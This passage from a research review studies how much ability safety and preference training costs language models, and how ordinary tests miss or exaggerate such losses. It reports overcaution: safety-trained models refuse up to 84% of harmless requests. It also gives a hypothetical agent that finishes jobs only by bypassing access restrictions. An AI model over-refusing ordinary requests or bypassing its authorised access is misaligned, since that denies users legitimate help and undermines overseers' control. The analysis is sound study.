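Here $a$ is the aligned model, $C$ is a model's score, and $U$ is the set of models that a developer with no duty to align could build on the same budget. That developer could also choose the aligned model, so $a$ belongs to $U$ and the tax cannot be negative. This is the right comparison for the argument about competition, because a competitor can also copy the helpful part of the training and leave out the rest. RLHF's popularity therefore doesn't show that companies will accept a tax for the parts of alignment that customers don't want.

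The essay's reply to the reader distinguishes methods that can serve either alignment or capability from methods that inherently improve both. With the second kind, a developer who dropped the alignment would lose the capability too. The tax would be zero under the stricter definition, but nobody would gain by dropping the alignment, which is the practical aim. RLHF, the reply's best example, is doubtful because developers choose what it rewards. The reply also suggests building systems whose own goals include other agents' interests, but only as a possibility to investigate.

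The essay's survey of more than 100 alignment researchers provides little support for a negative tax. About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive, but someone could reject such a strong statement and still expect a positive tax.

A more serious objection, in another comment on the essay, is that alignment research might improve AI systems on average but still leave safe advanced systems harder to build than dangerous ones. The authors accept this and say they value only methods that improve safety and capability together.

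### Microsoft's stated ranking

A developer can decide in advance that some alignment is worth a loss of performance. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published on 14 September 2026, puts human control first. The Greek technology site InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that Microsoft accepts that its models may lose generality, autonomy or capability as a result. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* explains that a model must fail a task if it can't complete it without breaking a rule in the code.

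Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) describes the draft's order of precedence, in which the code comes first, then the deploying organisation's policies, then the user's instructions. Neither organisations nor users can switch off the requirements for human control. Models must accept correction and shutdown, stay within their authorised access, and leave their actions visible to human auditors.

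These rules can lower a model's score without reducing its abilities. An agent that could finish 90 of 100 jobs, six of them only by bypassing an access restriction, would finish 84 if it followed the rules. Leike's definition counts the six jobs as a performance tax, although the model is still able to do them. Extra attempts would recover those jobs only if the agent found a permitted way to do them.

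Microsoft also recognises that restrictions have drawbacks. In the draft, it tells models to weigh the risk of enabling harm against that of refusing legitimate requests. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft acknowledges that some authorised organisations, such as those in defensive cybersecurity, may need capabilities that the ordinary settings do not provide. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the company asked in its public consultation how it could "continue to accelerate progress" while keeping the necessary safety constraints.

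Microsoft had not yet used the code to train its models when it published the draft. It planned to release a revised version by the end of 2026 and use it to guide development from 2027. The draft is evidence that a large developer will publicly rank control above capability, but not that it will keep to that ranking if it starts losing customers. Stronger evidence would be capability scores that fell after training on the code, and a decision to release the model anyway.

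Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, also called for AI companies to coordinate so that they keep control of the technology (Reuters interview, carried in The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*). This is Christiano's first approach, in which companies accept the alignment tax together. Coordination would reduce the competitive disadvantage of a company that follows strict rules.

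### What this would mean for the survey

If practitioners gave degradation more weight, they might align their models less or look for better alignment methods. Even if more respondents had chosen degradation risk in Sivapiran and Uddin's survey, it would be unclear which they would do, because those who want to avoid alignment and those who want to improve it would tick the same box. How practitioners behave after they find a capability loss would be more informative.

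| Response to a measured loss | Alignment | Old abilities | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip or weaken the alignment training | falls | recover | falls |
| Change the method | stays the same | recover | often rises |
| Accept the loss | stays the same | remain lower | stays the same |

When InstructGPT lost ability, OpenAI mixed pretraining text into RLHF. This restored much of what was lost but doubled the training time, and a team with less money might have dropped the alignment training instead.

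Sivapiran and Uddin advise teams to consider stopping when a model declines during SFT. A team that stops and tries a different recipe may end up with a model that is both capable and well aligned. A team that stops and releases the original model keeps the model's abilities but goes without the more secure or readable code it wanted. Releasing the original is still the right decision when alignment has made the code less reliable and barely more secure.

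Researchers could directly test how concern about capability loss affects alignment work. They could give teams the same model, budget and alignment goal, and tell a random half how much ability the model had lost after a first round of training. If the informed teams produced less aligned models than the other teams, the information would have discouraged them from pursuing alignment. If their models were equally aligned and more capable, the information would have led them to better methods. Repeating the experiment with a larger budget would show whether teams give up on alignment because they think it isn't worth the lost capability or because they can't afford to prevent the loss.

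## How much ability does safety and preference training cost?

If alignment training barely affects ability, practitioners can safely rank the risk low, and competitors have little reason to skip the training. The measured losses from safety training vary widely. Training on the same set of refusals lowered accuracy by 39 percentage points in one model with 7 billion weights and by less than two in another. Most other losses in recent experiments are below ten points, but few teams have tested the largest models.

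The safety tax is the ability a model loses when developers train it to refuse or otherwise handle harmful requests. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the fall in a model's average score on harmless reasoning problems, and counts any gain as a tax of zero.

### The Safety Tax experiment

Huang, Hu and colleagues named this loss in *Safety Tax* (March 2025). They studied a simplified version of the way companies such as DeepSeek build reasoning models. An instruction-tuned model first goes through reasoning training, where it learns to think at length before it answers. It then goes through safety training, where it learns from harmful questions paired with refusals.

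Huang and colleagues skipped the first stage by downloading s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from Alibaba's Qwen-32B-Instruct. For the second stage, they used SFT to train all 32 billion weights in five passes over 1,000 examples, which took 10 to 15 minutes on eight GPUs.

The researchers compared two data sets. In DirectRefusal, which they made, every harmful question is followed by the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", and then a refusal. In SafeChain, the refusal comes after several paragraphs of reasoning about the request, written by a version of DeepSeek-R1. The last column of the table gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that received a harmful answer, as judged by a separate moderation model.

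| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points. The model scored lower on all three tests than it had before its reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by seven points. On AIME, the model solved three fewer of the 30 problems, which could be chance, but it also solved 21 fewer of the 500 problems in MATH-500.

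The table also shows that reasoning training had raised the share of harmful answers by 44 points, which is why a developer would want the second stage. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) isolated one possible cause, visible thinking, by testing Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without it using the same weights. Thinking raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes they tested, from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, but only by 2 to 9 points. Most of the rise in s1.1-32B therefore probably came from reasoning training's changes to the weights.

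Huang and colleagues repeated the safety training on two more 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, a DeepSeek model and LIMO, and tested them on GPQA. Training with DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. Training with SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by one point and LIMO's by eight.

They concluded that the trade-off between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable. The LIMO result doesn't fit that conclusion well, because SafeChain lowered the model's reasoning score by eight points and also left it slightly more harmful (30.5%, up from 29.5%). Safety training can therefore reduce ability without making a model safer. *EvalSafetyGap*, a review from June 2026, is more cautious. It describes the trade-off as dependent on the training and the tests, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

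### Why DirectRefusal cost more

Refusals contain no mathematics, so it may seem odd that they can damage it. Sun and colleagues show how this happens in a single training step. The reasoning performance that a step loses because of its safety component is approximately

$$\Delta^{\mathrm{tax}}\approx-\eta\,\langle g_s,\,g_r\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is again the step size, and $g_s$ and $g_r$ are the directions in which the model's error rises fastest on safety examples and reasoning problems, respectively. Their inner product, $\langle g_s,g_r\rangle$, is positive when they point broadly the same way and negative when they point broadly opposite ways.

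When the goals of safety and reasoning conflict, a training step that makes the model safer makes its reasoning worse. DirectRefusal probably creates a strong conflict because all 1,000 examples train the model to stop thinking after one sentence, while a competition problem may take thousands of words of thinking. SafeChain's examples preserve the model's habit of thinking at length.

However, the length of the thinking can't be the whole explanation. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the same model, on DirectRefusal and on two data sets that include reasoning about each request. They tested it on science, mathematics and general knowledge, and scored its safety as the average share of safe responses on three tests.

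| Training data for s1.1-7B | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 98.4% |

R1-ACT and STAR-1 made the model equally safe, but R1-ACT lowered its reasoning score by 37 points, compared with only 17 for STAR-1. Xie and colleagues attribute this loss to differences between the training text and what the model would write itself. As they increased the number of DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, the model's answers to mathematics problems became less like its original ones, and accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%.

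That correlation is weak evidence, because a model that stops solving problems will write different answers whatever the cause. Changing the training data is a better test. When the model rephrased the DirectRefusal examples in its own words before training on them, it lost nine points instead of 39. Rephrasing recovered only three of the 17 points lost to STAR-1, so unfamiliar wording seems to explain much of the loss from DirectRefusal but little of that from STAR-1.

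Much of the DirectRefusal training may also have been unnecessary. With only ten examples, the model responded safely 89% of the time, and with ten from STAR-1 it reached 98%. If most of the safety comes from the first few examples and most of the damage from the hundreds that follow, overtraining partly explains the capability loss in these experiments.

Some of the lost points may reflect unusable answers rather than weaker reasoning. After R1-ACT training, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, where guessing would give about 10%. A score that far below chance suggests that many replies contained no usable answer. The model may have run out of tokens, since the 5,000-token limit covered both thinking and answer, or it may have answered in the wrong format.

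### Replications and exceptions

Xie and colleagues also repeated the DirectRefusal experiment on s1.1-32B itself, with the same learning rate and number of passes. The GPQA score fell from 60.1% to 35.4%, close to the original drop from 58.6% to 35.4%. On MATH-500, however, the model scored 74.4% after training, compared with 48.8% in the original experiment. The tax is therefore real for this model, but its size on a given test can differ by 26 points between two attempts at the same experiment. The replication was also not fully independent, since Tiansheng Huang worked on both papers.

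The clearest exception comes from *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), which used a gentler form of training called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. In the table, "Reasoning" is the average score on four mathematics and science tests, "HarmBench" measures harmful answers, and the last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model refused.

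| Model, before and after DirectRefusal | Reasoning | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0 → 40.6% | 68.4 → 43.9% | 5.2 → 83.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9 → 64.0% | 52.7 → 38.5% | 1.2 → 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5 → 74.3% | 38.2 → 33.1% | 0.8 → 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.1 → 78.0% | 35.1 → 24.4% | 0.4 → 37.6% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 53.8 → 52.9% | 67.3 → 66.1% | 0.0 → 8.4% |
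| R1-Distill-7B | 69.2 → 67.6% | 57.0 → 52.3% | 1.2 → 43.6% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.7 → 62.9% | 52.3 → 32.4% | 0.4 → 50.0% |

No model lost more than five points of reasoning. But the training also achieved much less, since even the safest model gave harmful answers to 24% of the HarmBench requests. These results show that light training does little damage, but not that a model can become as safe as s1.1-32B did after DirectRefusal while losing so little reasoning ability.

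Qwen3-8B's gain probably comes from a starting score on GPQA that understated its ability. Before training, it scored lower on GPQA than the 4-billion-weight model. Its score rose from 51% to 59% after training, and it rose by at least seven points with each of the other five safety methods Lee and colleagues tried. Its average on the other three tests barely changed.

Other researchers have reported a GPQA gain from SafeChain. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) attributes it to the extra reasoning data in the training, which would mean the safety training itself did not help. That explanation can't account for the gain from DirectRefusal, which has no such data.

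Huang and colleagues used only SFT and left open whether reinforcement learning would also cause a loss. Sun and colleagues' comparisons suggest that it does, but a smaller one. They applied several safety methods to three sizes of R1-Distill and averaged each model's scores on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, used here with a reward for safe responses. The table shows the change in average score, in points.

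| Safety training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 (SFT) | −2.5 | −4.0 | −4.7 |
| PPO | −1.9 | −3.4 | −1.1 |
| GRPO | −1.7 | −3.8 | −0.9 |
| TARS (reinforcement learning) | +0.1 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| Alpha-Align (reinforcement learning) | −2.0 | −5.6 | −9.0 |

Scores fell in 14 of 15 cases, and the average drop across all 15 was 2.9 points. Sun and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had little reason to tune the methods tested here well, so the losses may be somewhat exaggerated. There is no sign that the loss shrinks steadily with model size in this range, and for two of the methods it grew.

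The size of the loss also depends on the test. STAR-1 lowered the 7-billion-weight model's score by four points on those five tests, but by only 0.2 points on GDPval and one point on ProfBench, two tests of professional work. A team that wants help with office tasks might not notice a loss that would matter to one that needs mathematics or code.

### Larger and newer models

Evidence from newer open models is mixed. In *ReSI*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly attacked four models and trained them on the successful attacks. They accepted a new version only if it still followed instructions and answered harmless requests nearly as well as the original. They also trained the models with two existing methods, A3 and MAGIC.

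| Model | Attacks that succeeded before training | GPQA after ReSI | MMLU-Pro after ReSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3.8% | +3.0 | −0.8 |
| Safin-1 (35B) | 0.3% | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.3% | +1.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 53.5% | −5.1 | −3.3 |

The attack figures are for HarmBench. Ministral, the smallest and initially least safe model, lost the most ability, and it also lost ability with both other methods. This could be because of its size, its poor initial safety or something else about it. GPQA has only 198 questions and each result comes from a single run, so the gains of two to six questions could be due to chance.

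The DeepSeek-V4-Flash results again show that the loss of ability doesn't depend simply on how much safety a model gains. ReSI reduced successful attacks from 33% to 2% with almost no loss on GPQA or MMLU-Pro. MAGIC reduced them only to 30%, yet lowered the model's scores by six points on GPQA and seven on MMLU-Pro. Instruction following fell more consistently, in nine of the 11 combinations of model and method, usually by one to four points.

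*COSMO-RL* (2025) reports that harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 21.8% to 0.5% after reinforcement learning on a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model's GPQA score fell by one point and its MATH-500 score by 1.4, while three other ability scores rose by seven to nine points. Learning to refuse harmful requests is unlikely to produce gains that large on its own, so the training probably also improved other skills.

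Sun and colleagues applied their own method to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. The share of safe answers on their main test rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share with safe reasoning rose from 38% to 73%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. This small loss occurred even though the method includes training on reasoning problems and a correction for conflicts between safety and reasoning. Sun and colleagues report mathematics and coding scores for their smaller models, but MMLU is the only ability score they give for the full model.

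The loss of ability also occurs in larger models, but the 20- and 30-point losses come only from models with 7 and 32 billion parameters that researchers trained heavily on safety data alone. The experiments at 70 and 671 billion parameters used different methods, so they can't show whether a larger model would lose less ability under DirectRefusal.

### What accuracy scores miss

Accuracy scores can miss a model's refusals of harmless requests. In Lee and colleagues' results, Qwen3-4B lost 0.2 points of reasoning accuracy with DirectRefusal but began to refuse 32% of harmless requests. A user who asks an innocent question, such as how to kill a computer process, may not get an answer. Xie and colleagues found the same problem in s1.1-7B, which answered all such requests before safety training and only half of them afterwards.

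Preference training can also make answers less varied. RLHF aims at a model in which each answer's original probability is multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. Suppose a model has four equally good ways to answer a question and uses each a quarter of the time. People slightly prefer the most familiar one, so its reward is 0.2 higher than the others'. If $\beta$ is 0.1, training multiplies its odds against each of the others by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the model now gives that answer 71% of the time.

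One way to measure the loss is the effective number of answers,

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$. In the example it falls from 4 to 2.5. Accuracy stays at 100% throughout, because all four answers were correct.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues found in 2023 that models gave less varied answers after RLHF than after SFT (*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*). Safety training can have a similar effect. Xie and colleagues read their models' replies to harmless requests and found that the models trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 relied heavily on stock phrases from the training data.

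A loss of variety matters most to people who ask for several answers, such as a writer looking for ideas or a programmer who runs many attempts and keeps the one that passes the tests. Extra answers add little if they are nearly identical. Lee and colleagues sampled eight answers to each reasoning problem but reported their average accuracy, which can stay the same when variety falls. The share of problems solved by at least one of the eight answers would be more informative.

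Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives its answers a probability of 70%. Researchers usually sort answers into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total number, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share of the group that is correct, and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is its average confidence. Pretraining favours good calibration, because a model predicts text best when its probabilities match how often things occur, but preference training has no such effect. If a model gives one of two answers a probability of 70% and the reward again favours that answer by 0.2, its confidence rises to about 95%. It still picks the same answer, so its accuracy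 doesn't change, but its calibration error on such questions grows from zero to about 25 points.

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that the model's calibration error on part of MMLU rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. These figures concern the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. The confidence a model expresses in words can err in the other direction, as when InstructGPT hedged about what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin.

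### The measurements side by side

The table combines these results with those from earlier studies. Changes are in percentage points, and a minus sign means a loss of ability.

| Study | Model size | Training | Ability tested | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 175B | RLHF alone | questions about a passage | −17.8 |
| Bai and colleagues | 13B and 52B | RLHF | seven general tests, with examples | about 0 |
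| Sivapiran and Uddin | 1.3B to 8B | SFT, then preference training | working code | −1.1 on average |
| Yang and colleagues | 32B | SFT, then general reinforcement learning | competition mathematics | −2.4 |
| Guo and colleagues | 671B | reinforcement learning for reasoning and preferences | competition mathematics | +1.7 |
| Huang and colleagues | 32B | SFT on DirectRefusal | mathematics and science | −30.9 |
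| Huang and colleagues | 32B | SFT on SafeChain | mathematics and science | −7.1 |
| Xie and colleagues | 7B | SFT on DirectRefusal | mathematics, science and knowledge | −39.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | 32B | SFT on DirectRefusal | mathematics and science | −21.4 |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.6B to 8B | LoRA on DirectRefusal | mathematics and science | −4.7 to +1.9 |
| Sun and colleagues | 1.5B to 14B | PPO or GRPO for safety | mathematics, code and knowledge | −3.8 to −0.9 |
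| Zheng and colleagues | 14B | ReSI | graduate-level science | −5.1 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 27B | ReSI | graduate-level science | +3.0 |
| *COSMO-RL* | 70B | reinforcement learning | mathematics | −1.4 |
| Sun and colleagues | 671B | reinforcement learning with safeguards for reasoning | general knowledge | −1.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, size undisclosed | post-training | calibration | error up 6.7 |

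Training method explains more of the variation in losses than model size does. Every loss above ten points followed training that changed all the weights and included nothing to maintain the tested ability, though Bai and colleagues' larger models went through such training without serious damage. Losses were usually below five points when training was lighter or included data for the tested ability, but even a loss of that size can matter when a team is choosing between two similar models.

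The table has no result for plain refusal training on a reasoning model above 32 billion parameters, and none for mathematics or code after dedicated safety training on a 671-billion-parameter model. It has one figure for calibration, from 2023, and none for variety. Work on how alignment changes with scale does not fill these gaps. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how many training examples models of up to 72 billion parameters need to reach a safety target, but not whether that training reduces their ability.

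The gap is widest for the leading closed models, because only the companies that build them can measure the tax.

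## Would ordinary tests reveal the loss?

A company that tests its model before and after alignment training may still miss a loss, depending on how it scores the tests. If routine testing catches the losses that matter, practitioners can safely rank the risk low because they will find the damage before release. Recent studies suggest that ordinary tests detect broad declines but often miss losses offset by gains elsewhere, as well as losses in skills or habits that nobody thought to test. Careless scoring can also make a model's abilities appear to have collapsed when they have not.

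### How an average hides a loss

Most teams compare average scores. Kim and colleagues, for example, define forgetting as the fall in a model's average over several general benchmarks. If a model's score falls by 30 points on one of 20 equally weighted benchmarks and stays the same on the rest, its average falls by only 1.5 points. A single benchmark's score can also hide a loss, because it stays the same if the model starts to get 100 questions wrong that it used to get right and starts to get 100 others right.

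This doesn't matter much if the questions are interchangeable, as two similar sums are. Facts are different. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, point out that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore compared nearly 30 models with their earlier versions question by question, on 12 public benchmarks. They measured forgetting ($F$) and its opposite, backward transfer ($BT$):

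$$F=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{a_i^{\mathrm{pre}}=1\ \text{and}\ a_i^{\mathrm{post}}=0\},\qquad BT=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{a_i^{\mathrm{pre}}=0\ \text{and}\ a_i^{\mathrm{post}}=1\}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, and $a_i$ is 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, before (pre) or after (post) training. The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. $F$ is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, and $BT$ is the share that went from wrong to right. The average score changes by $BT-F$, so it can change little even when $F$ is large.

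Some of these switches are luck. On a multiple-choice test, a model may guess right before training and wrong afterwards without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among $k$ options. For every $k-1$ wrong guesses there is then, on average, one lucky one. If the model's accuracy is $\bar a$, lucky guesses make up $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$ of all answers. The correction for chance is

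$$F_{\mathrm{chance}}=\frac{1-\bar a^{\mathrm{pre}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-\bar a^{\mathrm{post}}\big),\qquad F_{\mathrm{true}}=\max\big(F-F_{\mathrm{chance}},\,0\big)$$

The first factor is the share of questions the model guessed right before training, and the second is the share it gets wrong afterwards. The correction for $BT$ has the same value.

Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-option test both before and after training, but 10% of the answers changed from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. Lucky guesses made up $0.2/3$, or 6.7%, of the original answers. Multiplying this by the 20% of questions the model gets wrong after training shows that chance explains 1.3 of the 10 points lost. The model has therefore lost about 8.7 points beyond chance, even though its overall score is still 80%.

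Harmon and colleagues give a different example, in which accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%. They put the corrected figure at about 6%, but their formula gives $10-\frac{0.2}{3}\times0.3\times100=8$%. The error is in an illustration, and nothing suggests that it affects their results.

The correction is probably too small. It treats the questions a model guessed right as no harder than the rest, but a model that had to guess on a question before will often have to guess again. In the 80% example, if the model still has to guess on all of those questions, three quarters of its lucky answers will become wrong. Chance would then account for 5 points instead of 1.3.

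A tester can measure this noise by running the unchanged model twice and counting the switches. One of Harmon and colleagues' comparisons comes close to this. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model, hardly changed during its reinforcement learning but still showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer after the correction. The leftover noise is therefore probably about one point for a strong model, and likely more for weaker models because they guess more often.

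### What the question-by-question counts found

The table gives Harmon and colleagues' totals by kind of training, after the correction for chance.

| Training | Models | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4 to 8.0% | 4.2 to 6.2% |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B | 6.7 to 8.5% | 8.2 to 11.0% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8% | 11.4% |
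| Reasoning training from a base model | QwQ and R1-Distill, 7B to 32B | 5.4 to 9.3% | 10.0 to 15.4% |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1 and LIMO, 7B to 32B | 2.6 to 7.7% | 5.8 to 9.1% |
| Reasoning training from an instruction-tuned model, much data | seven models, 7B to 32B | 1.3 to 28.8% | 1.4 to 9.7% |

Harmon and colleagues describe most of this forgetting as low to moderate, and less than they would expect from earlier research. Many earlier experiments trained a model on one task after another, whereas developers usually train on a broad mixture. One earlier study they review found a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The two findings differ more than the figures show, because Harmon and colleagues count every lost answer, while gains offset some of the losses in an average score.

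Most of the exceptions were models trained on narrow data. OpenMath2, a mathematics model, lost 28.8%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which is not in the table, lost 21.4%. Two Nemotron models for code lost 15% and 18%. Some of the code models' loss was due to formatting, because they often put their answers inside Python code, where the scoring software could miss them.

Losses also varied by subject. These are the figures for Qwen2.5-32B after instruction tuning:

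| Subject | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.5% | 15.9% |
| Science and technology | 4.4% | 9.5% |
| Logic | 4.6% | 9.0% |
| Common sense | 3.7% | 7.5% |
| Language | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Liberal arts | 5.3% | 4.6% |
| Knowledge | 15.3% | 7.7% |
| Culture | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| All subjects | 6.7% | 8.2% |

An ordinary comparison would show an overall improvement of about 1.5 points and almost no change in liberal arts, even though the model lost 5.3% of the answers there. A tester would see the losses in culture and knowledge only by looking at each subject separately.

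The "culture" category consists of two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations, and the "knowledge" category includes counting objects, so the large losses in these categories are weak evidence that the model forgot facts about the world.

Larger models usually forgot less. Forgetting after instruction tuning fell from 8.5% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 6.7% in the 32-billion-parameter version. In the s1.1 reasoning models, it fell from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 3.9% at 32 billion. But in the culture category, the largest Qwen2.5 lost more after instruction tuning than the smallest did.

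The instruction-tuned models here are finished releases, so the comparison covers everything their developers did after pretraining and cannot isolate the effect of preference training. It does show that a team could look for hidden losses with little extra work, since it already runs the tests and only has to save the result for each question, not just the average.

Even when a team saves the results, a statistical test can miss losses if it measures only the balance of losses and gains. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which checks whether the original model was right on more than half of the questions that only one of the two models, original or changed, answered correctly. On a test of 1,000 questions, 60 losses and 40 gains give a $p$-value of 0.028, so the method can detect a two-point fall in accuracy. With 100 losses and 100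 gains, the $p$-value is 0.53, and the model passes. This is the right result if the team cares only about the total, but not if its users depend on particular answers.

### One skill can collapse while others survive

Averages across tasks can be just as misleading. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, used DPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, on material about US company filings. The training objective included an SFT term to keep the preferred answers probable. Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds, which determine random choices such as the order of the data.

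In about two thirds of the 549 training pairs, the preferred answer was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shorter version without the figures and dates. In the rest, the preferred answer called the right software tool and the rejected one called a wrong tool. Yuan then tested the model on three tasks, with 160 questions each:

- In extraction, the model reads a passage and returns the company's stock symbol, the section of the filing and the date.
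- In JSON calls, it requests a software tool in JSON, a structured text format.
- In routing, it sorts a request into one of five categories by replying with a fixed label.

| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Change | 90% interval across seeds | 90% interval across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 |
| JSON calls | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
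| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

The average score over the three tasks fell by about 11 points, which doesn't reflect the change on any one of them. A team would have seen no damage if it had tested only extraction, and would probably have discarded the model if it had tested only routing.

The routing loss also varied by chance, from 17 to 45 points across the eight seeds, although the data and settings were the same.

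Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because a bare label is the format least like the long answers that the training favoured, but three tasks are too few to confirm this. A lack of practice cannot be the whole explanation, because the DPO data contained no examples of either routing or extraction, and extraction survived. The model had also practised routing in its earlier SFT, which did not include the extraction format.

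### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Developers often report that a score did not change significantly, but this may not rule out a large loss. If accuracy falls by three points, with a 90% interval from −8 to +2, the fall is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a loss of eight points. Smaller tests give wider intervals, so a team that tests its model very little will rarely find a significant loss.

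Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The tester first chooses $\delta$, the smallest change that would matter, and starts from the assumption that the true change $\Delta$ is at least that large:

$$H_0:\ |\Delta|\ge\delta\qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ |\Delta|<\delta$$

The tester may conclude that the ability has survived only if the whole 90% interval for $\Delta$ lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. This procedure is called TOST ("two one-sided tests"). One test rules out a loss of $\delta$ or more, and the other rules out a gain of that size. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test has a 5% error rate. In the example above, a tester with $\delta=5$ could not conclude that the ability had survived, because the interval reaches −8.

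Yuan set $\delta$ at five points, or eight of the 160 questions, before running six of the eight seeds. To pass, a task had to meet this standard in both intervals and stay within five points in at least seven of the eight runs. Extraction passed easily, and routing met none of these requirements.

The result for JSON calls shows that the two kinds of test check for different things. The interval across seeds excludes zero and lies within five points, so the loss is probably real but small. However, the interval across questions extends past five points, to −5.31, so Yuan could not declare the ability preserved.

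The choice of $\delta$ is a judgement, and five points is a loose bound. Sivapiran and Uddin's models lost about one point on average, which a test with this bound would usually accept. With a bound of one point, even Yuan's extraction result would fail. The width of an interval shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so a bound five times tighter needs roughly 25 times as many, or 4,000 instead of 160. A small team can therefore rule out a large loss, but probably not a loss of one point.

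### A collapse that never happened

Tests can also show a loss that didn't happen. About halfway through training, Yuan's extraction score appeared to fall to 0.616 when the scoring software required an exact match with the expected answer, but the same answers scored 0.988 after the scoring was corrected. In one run, 72 of 160 answers failed the exact match, and 69 of them differed from the expected answer only in format, such as "1" instead of "Item 1". The corrected rule ignores this difference but still counts a wrong section, company or date as an error.

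Yuan noticed the problem in a pilot run and settled on the new rule before the main experiment, so there is little reason to suspect that the rule was chosen to make the result look better. By the end of training, the share of answers with such differences had fallen from 37% to 9%. A team that would stop at an early decline should read some of the failed answers first. Still, exact matching is the right standard if the customer's software accepts only "Item 1".

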